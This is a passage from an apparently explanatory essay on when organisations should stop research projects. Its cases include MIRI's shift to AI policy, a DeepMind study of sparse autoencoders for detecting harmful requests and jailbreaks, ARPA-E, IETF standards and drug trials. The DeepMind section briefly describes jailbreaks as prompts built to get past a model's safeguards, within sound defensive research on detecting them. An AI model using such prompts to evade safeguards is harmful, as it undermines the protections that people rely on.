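Secrecy also reduced what could be salvaged from the research, because other alignment researchers cannot learn from MIRI's failed attempts or try to fix them unless MIRI shares them.

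### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while supporting some of the old research on a smaller scale, but it found no technical plan it trusted. In 2023 its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change MIRI's new top priority.

Bourgon gives two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought the new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but better than any other he knew of. One colleague disagreed in the same post, arguing that in the longer term MIRI was better suited to research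 than to public campaigning.

MIRI retargeted its work but kept its wider purpose of preventing a catastrophe. By late 2025 it supported only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a separate team had drafted an international agreement. Spending that year was about $7.1 million, close to the 2020 level. Ending the research therefore freed people and money for other work but did not shrink the organisation for long.

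Donors supported the new direction. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser and later gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million, which roughly tripled its reserves. They were funding campaigning and policy work, so their gifts are not evidence about whether the old research deserved more time. In October 2026 MIRI was still publishing policy memos, including one on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

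### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern, and M is the number of patterns in the dictionary. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many patterns at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers hoped each pattern would correspond to a concept people could understand, such as danger or profanity.

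Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the patterns against, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test. They reasoned that if the method was on the right track, it should already help with a task people cared about for other reasons. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

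The simpler method, a linear probe, decides whether a request is harmful by adding up the activations, each multiplied by a weight learned from labelled examples. The other classifier worked similarly but could use only a few of the autoencoder's patterns. The team expected this limit to help it classify unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training examples.

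The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 examples, using the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some requests only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The score was the chance that a classifier would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

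The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A classifier that used a single autoencoder pattern could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 patterns it did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoder also lost useful information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data.

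The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to improve the data. One pattern responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues said that this test alone would not have changed their direction. Other researchers had also had disappointing results using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for an advantage in difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers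 write that they had wanted autoencoders to succeed, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple method for comparison.

Several weak results can together justify a large change of mind. Suppose a valuable method would fail a test like these 60% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time. If both kinds of method are equally likely at the start, one failure lowers the chance that the method is valuable to 39%, and four independent failures lower it to 14%.

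DeepMind's team reduced its basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It moved to other questions, such as the workings of models that reason at length. The team said it might return to the basic research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress in fixing the method's main faults.

### Researchers who still saw a use for the method

Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, objected that even a perfect one might fail DeepMind's test. If he is right, the failures are much weaker evidence against the method. In the calculation above, if a valuable method would fail 90% of the time instead of 60%, four failures lower the chance that the method is valuable only to 45%.

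Marks thought autoencoders were most promising where researchers lack the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. He and his colleagues had used one to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words later turned out to work too, so the task was easier than he had thought. He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should lower their expectations.

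A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on many disappointments, and that a method as good as people had hoped should not need such a long search for uses. One study had found autoencoders slightly better at detecting biological misuse, but Kantamneni and Engels found that such advantages did not hold consistently against a stronger type of probe.

Evidence from 2026 has mostly supported the DeepMind team's doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Rebuilding activations accurately was therefore a poor measure of progress, as the power of NIF's laser had been. Researchers were still testing and improving autoencoders but had not shown that the method could do what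 its strongest supporters first hoped.

### What each group could have fixed in advance

MIRI could have given an outside reviewer a list of the short-term feats Soares mentioned, with a date for each. It could also have published yearly scores from 1 to 5 for its private research, which would have revealed almost nothing about the content. Several low scores in a row by 2019 might have led MIRI to postpone its hiring.

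DeepMind's team had a clearer standard. It wanted autoencoders to beat the simpler method, or at least come close while doing something different. But it did not publish in advance how close they had to come, or how many tasks they had to fail before it cut back the work. It could also have asked supporters such as Marks to agree on a fair test beforehand. One reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request, because autoencoders are supposed to find the concepts the model uses.

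Either group may have stopped too early. Some of MIRI's staff still had hope in the theory in 2020, and early theoretical work can take years to prove useful. A commenter on Kwa's account notes that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger worked out basic features of the genetic molecule in 1944, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and that his ideas guided those who discovered it. But MIRI would also have had to persuade AI companies to adopt a foundation it had not designed to compete on speed or efficiency. If Soares was right about the deadline, stopping was reasonable.

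A mistake by DeepMind's team would be easier to correct than one by MIRI. Other groups still work on autoencoders, and anyone can compare a better version with the linear probe's score of 0.999. If MIRI abandoned a good idea, outsiders may never find out, because they do not know what the idea was.

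## Evidence from large samples of research projects

Famous cases such as Concorde, Waymo and NIF are a poor guide to how often organisations stop too late or too early. A more representative sample would include every project an organisation started, even those it dropped without publicity. Researchers have studied such samples from American energy research, internet standards and drug development. Most of the projects were much smaller and shorter than a moonshot, but the samples show how people decide when they face the same choice many times.

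### ARPA-E's quarterly reviews

In 2007 Congress authorised the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the Department of Energy, to support risky energy research that industry was unlikely to fund alone. It was modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how the director who took over DARPA in 2001 made greater use of "go/no-go" milestones, which a team had to meet for its project to continue. ARPA-E leaves more to the judgement of its program directors, who usually serve for three years. They review each project every quarter and can extend, shrink or redirect it. They can also end a stalled project quickly, according to *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today.

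The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covers the agency's first six years, when the average award was $2.3 million. Program directors often changed a project's plan. On average, they added $0.2 million to its budget and half a year to its length. At least 45% of projects gained or lost a milestone. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record changes to the content or date of existing milestones.

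Few projects ended early. The National Academies count 25 that did among 440 completed projects, or about 6%. Elsewhere they give the number of completed projects as 234, which would make the share about 11%.

Each quarter, program directors rated projects green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed major milestones and may not recover). About 7% of the ratings were red. Ratings changed from one quarter to the next as follows:

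| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating three months later. Some projects stayed red for several quarters in a row, then recovered and ran to their planned end. A strict rule to stop after two red quarters would have ended these projects, perhaps because of something as temporary as an investigator's illness.

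These figures may make recovery look easier than it was. When a team missed a milestone, the program director could make it easier, delay it or drop it, so a project's rating might turn green because its target had changed. The table also covers only projects that had a next quarter. All but three of the projects that ended early were rated red when they ended, and nobody knows how many of those would have recovered.

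Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data and found that its staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Managers were therefore responding to bad news, though they could do so by giving a late project more time as well as by cutting it back. Projects that had their time or money cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Managers may have correctly picked the weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the work.

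Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also accepts high risks at the start. ARPA-E took such risks. When proposals had the same average score from outside reviewers, it was more likely to choose the ones they disagreed about. This fits Roberts and Weitzman's model, in which uncertainty is valuable to a funder that can stop early. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies committee, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

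The National Academies found no link between a change of program director and either a project's early termination or its final rating. About 70% of projects had at least one change of director, usually for reasons unrelated to the project, because directors serve fixed terms. If directors protected projects they had chosen, their successors should have ended more of those projects, as new bank executives wrote off more bad loans.

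This is only weak evidence against self-justification at ARPA-E. Few projects ended early, and those that did had less time to get a new director, which could hide an effect. The comparison also cannot rule out a sunk-cost effect, because a new director inherits the project's past spending.

### When authors give up on an internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organisation that develops the technical rules computers use to communicate online. Anyone can submit a proposal, which its authors revise in response to comments until they give up or the group reaches a rough consensus and publishes it.

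Ganglmair and colleagues followed 16,091 proposed standards that authors began between 1996 and 2009. Only 24% were published. Authors abandoned almost 40% without revising them once, but the chance of abandoning a proposal at any one version fell below 10% by the fifth version.

Authors who had done more work were less likely to quit, which looks like a sunk-cost effect. But this pattern could also arise because weak proposals drop out early, or because some of the remaining ones already have consensus and need only polishing. To account for this, Ganglmair and colleagues fitted a version of the breakthrough model in which reaching consensus is the breakthrough.

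An estimated 59% of proposals were good enough to publish, and each revision gave a good proposal an estimated 17% chance of reaching consensus. Given these figures, the probability that a proposal is good falls from 59% to 36% after five unsuccessful revisions, and to 18% after ten.

The model implies that authors published only 31% of the good proposals and abandoned the rest. They may still have been right to stop, because "good" here means only publishable, and most published proposals brought a modest benefit compared with the time they took. The estimate is uncertain, because the share of good proposals ranges from 29% to 75% in other versions of the model.

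Ganglmair and colleagues cannot test for a sunk-cost effect, because they assume that authors decide rationally. They infer the cost of a revision from when authors stop, and express it in patent citations, which they use to measure a standard's value. The estimated cost falls from 2.35 citations for an early revision to 0.51 for the twentieth. They suggest that this is because later revisions involve smaller changes, or because switching to another project becomes less attractive. A sunk-cost effect could produce the same result, because authors who grew more reluctant to quit would keep revising, as they would if the cost had fallen.

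Pay could also affect how long engineers persist with a proposal. Some companies pay them a bonus when the IETF publishes it, while others pay for the time spent on it. Ganglmair and colleagues simulated both policies with the same total budget. Subsidising every revision produced more citations than a prize for publication, but it also paid authors to keep working on hopeless proposals. Net of the authors' own costs, the subsidy reduced the average project's value, and only small prizes raised it. In the 2025 journal version, Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that the best policy depends on how much other people benefit from the research.

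Attention from other engineers was associated with faster learning. In a version of the model that allows for such differences, a good proposal had a 15% chance of reaching consensus with each revision if it was in the quarter that attracted the fewest emails, and a 34% chance if it was in the quarter that attracted the most. Comments may help authors find out sooner whether an idea works, but promising ideas may also attract more comments.

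In another simulation, overconfident teams did much worse than pessimistic ones. Pessimistic teams gave up some good proposals, while overconfident teams spent a long time on bad ones. But this result depends on the payoff and may not apply to moonshots.

The earlier worked example shows why. The true chance that the target is reachable is 30%, a reachable target takes ten years on average, and each year costs $1 billion. A team that believes the chance is only 10%, or as high as 50%, will stop at the wrong time. The average loss, compared with stopping at the right time, is:

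| Value of success | Loss if the team believes 10% | Loss if the team believes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $500 billion | $10.6 billion | $1.9 billion |

The pessimistic team never starts when the prize is $50 billion, and it loses less than the overconfident team. When the prize is $500 billion, the pessimistic team starts but stops after 17 years instead of 30, and its pessimism costs more than five times as much as the other team's overconfidence.

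### Drug companies with only one drug

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I is a small trial, mainly of safety. Phase II is a larger trial that also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III can involve thousands of patients. After Phase I and again after Phase II, the company decides whether to pay for the next, more expensive phase.

A small company with only one drug may have to close if it drops that drug, while a large company can move its staff and money to another. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, asked whether this makes managers of young companies too reluctant to drop a drug. They studied 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They classed a company as young if its yearly revenue was no more than $30 million, and divided the young companies by whether they held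 at least $30 million in cash.

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Young, with little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Young, with ample cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

Young companies with ample cash moved far more of their drugs into Phase II, where the drugs did badly. Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients in their trials, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials.

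Guedj and Scharfstein explain the difference with a simple rule. A company acting in its shareholders' interests should begin Phase II if

pX − I ≥ L

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and L is what the company would get for the drug if it stopped. A manager who would lose something personally by stopping adds a private benefit, b, and continues if

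pX − I + b ≥ L

Suppose the trial costs $24 million, success would be worth $120 million, and an abandoned drug is worth nothing. Shareholders should want the trial only if its chance of success is at least 20%. A manager who gets a private benefit equivalent to $12 million from running the trial, whether or not it succeeds, will go ahead if the chance is at least 10%.

The private benefit, b, could be the manager's job, or skills that are useful only for that drug or company. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also stand for excessive optimism, in which case the manager sincerely believes that continuing is best for shareholders.

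There is little evidence that young companies take bigger risks because they are pursuing bigger rewards. The results did not change after controlling for each drug's novelty and market size. The few drugs that young companies brought to market also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year, compared with $204 million for mature companies' drugs.

But reluctance to stop cannot explain why so few drugs from young companies with ample cash reached Phase III. In the table, only 1 of their 41 drugs did so in the time allowed, compared with 22 of the 139 from mature companies. A company that advances its weak drugs as well as its good ones should still have the good ones to take to Phase III. The young companies may have started with worse drugs, run their trials less well or been unable to afford Phase III. With so few drugs, chance may also have played a part.

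Companies also choose which drugs to start testing, and the choice depends on the expected market as well as a drug's technical promise. Biotech companies and established ones may therefore be testing different sorts of drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, treats this as a central problem in comparing the two groups.

Past spending does not easily explain why young companies behaved differently. Both kinds of company had already paid for a Phase I trial, so a reluctance to waste that money should have affected both. But the cost may have felt larger to a small company, and Guedj and Scharfstein did not measure how much each company had spent. Ample cash does not reveal managers' motives either, because it lets them continue whether they want to save their jobs, avoid waste or prove that the drug works.

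Private incentives are still the most plausible explanation for much of the difference, and they need different remedies than a sunk-cost bias does. Teaching managers to ignore past spending will not help if they would lose their jobs by stopping the drug. The company's board could offer the manager a bonus for stopping, as X does, or a role in the next project. An outside partner may not be enough to counter these incentives. Many of the young companies were developing their drugs in alliances with large pharmaceutical companies, but those drugs were about as likely to enter Phase II as the others.

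### Venture capital and the wish to go public

Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drugs from private companies, partly because venture capital might affect the decision to continue. Venture investors usually provide money in stages, so they can refuse to pay for another trial if a drug looks weak. In Bergemann and Hege's model, outside investors stop funding projects too early.

Investors may also have a reason to continue projects too long. They often profit when a company first sells shares to the public, and having a drug in a later phase may make that sale easier. New venture funds have a particularly strong incentive to get a company to sell shares, because they need an early success to raise their next fund. If the public pays too much for the shares, investors can profit from continuing to develop a drug that is not worth its remaining cost.

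Repeated funding of a weak start-up does not by itself show a sunk-cost effect. To find one, a researcher would have to compare investors who had the same chance of selling their shares but had spent different amounts on companies with the same prospects.

### How companies react when a rival's drug fails

A company's own bad results are hard for outsiders to interpret because its managers know more about the drug than anyone else. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) avoids part of this problem by examining whether companies ended their own Phase II projects after a competitor's drug failed, using records of clinical drug projects from 1997 to 2014.

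A competitor's failure can make a project more or less attractive. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of success and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded, so its average value is $300 million. If a rival fails, success might be worth $1.5 billion because there is less competition. If the rival used a different approach, the chance of success is still 30% and the average value rises to $450 million. But if both drugs worked in the same way, the rival's failure might cut the chance to 15%, and the average value would fall to $225 million.

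Krieger compared projects that had received such news with similar projects that had not, allowing for how long each had been running:

| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

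Companies evidently considered whether a competitor's failure was relevant to their own drug. In the spring of 2018, for example, an Incyte cancer drug that blocked the enzyme IDO failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO drug, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have run Phase II trials for an extra 1,683 quarters in total, or 3.7% more. He estimates the savings at more than $2 billion. The savings are a benefit only if the abandoned drugs would have failed, and there is no way to tell from the records whether they would have.

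These findings are evidence against the strongest version of the sunk-cost explanation, in which companies continue projects regardless of what they learn. A rival's failure changes a drug's prospects but not what its owner has spent, and many owners responded to such failures. They may still have responded too little, but judging that would require knowing how much each failure lowered the other drug's chance of success.

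Companies with more advanced projects reacted less to rivals' failures. In Krieger's model, this is rational, because a company that has tested its own drug for longer has less to learn from a rival's. But it has also spent more, and its managers have had more time to tie their careers to the drug. All three explanations predict a weaker reaction, so the data can't be used to tell them apart.

Official records also miss projects that fade away. Krieger calls a drug a "zombie" if its owner never advances it and never announces that the project has ended. A company may leave a drug in this state because it hopes to return to it, or because announcing the failure would be embarrassing. Counting only official endings would make that company look more persistent than it is.

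### What a stopped project would have become

These samples include abandoned projects, but researchers cannot tell from when a project stopped what it would have produced if it had continued. The data are therefore more useful for identifying projects that ran too long than projects that ended too soon.

None of the studies fully solves this problem. The National Academies had no control group for ARPA-E and considered one extremely difficult to create. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate how many good proposals authors abandoned but cannot identify which ones. Comparing stopped projects with continued ones doesn't help much, because managers usually continue the projects they think are better.

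A funder could learn more by choosing at random which of its borderline projects to continue. If the projects continued this way often succeeded, it would know that it had been stopping too early. A funder could afford this for projects costing a few million dollars, but not for a large sample of billion-dollar programmes.

Even such an experiment could miss the successes that matter most. Azoulay and colleagues point out that one breakthrough can justify many failures, but nobody can accurately measure the frequency of one-in-a-thousand ideas in time to help policymakers. Suppose each of the 25 projects that ARPA-E ended early had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an invention worth $10 billion. Each project would have been worth $10 million on average, more than four times the typical award, so ending them would have been a mistake. Yet if the agency had continued all 25, there would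 have been a 97.5% chance that all of them would have failed.
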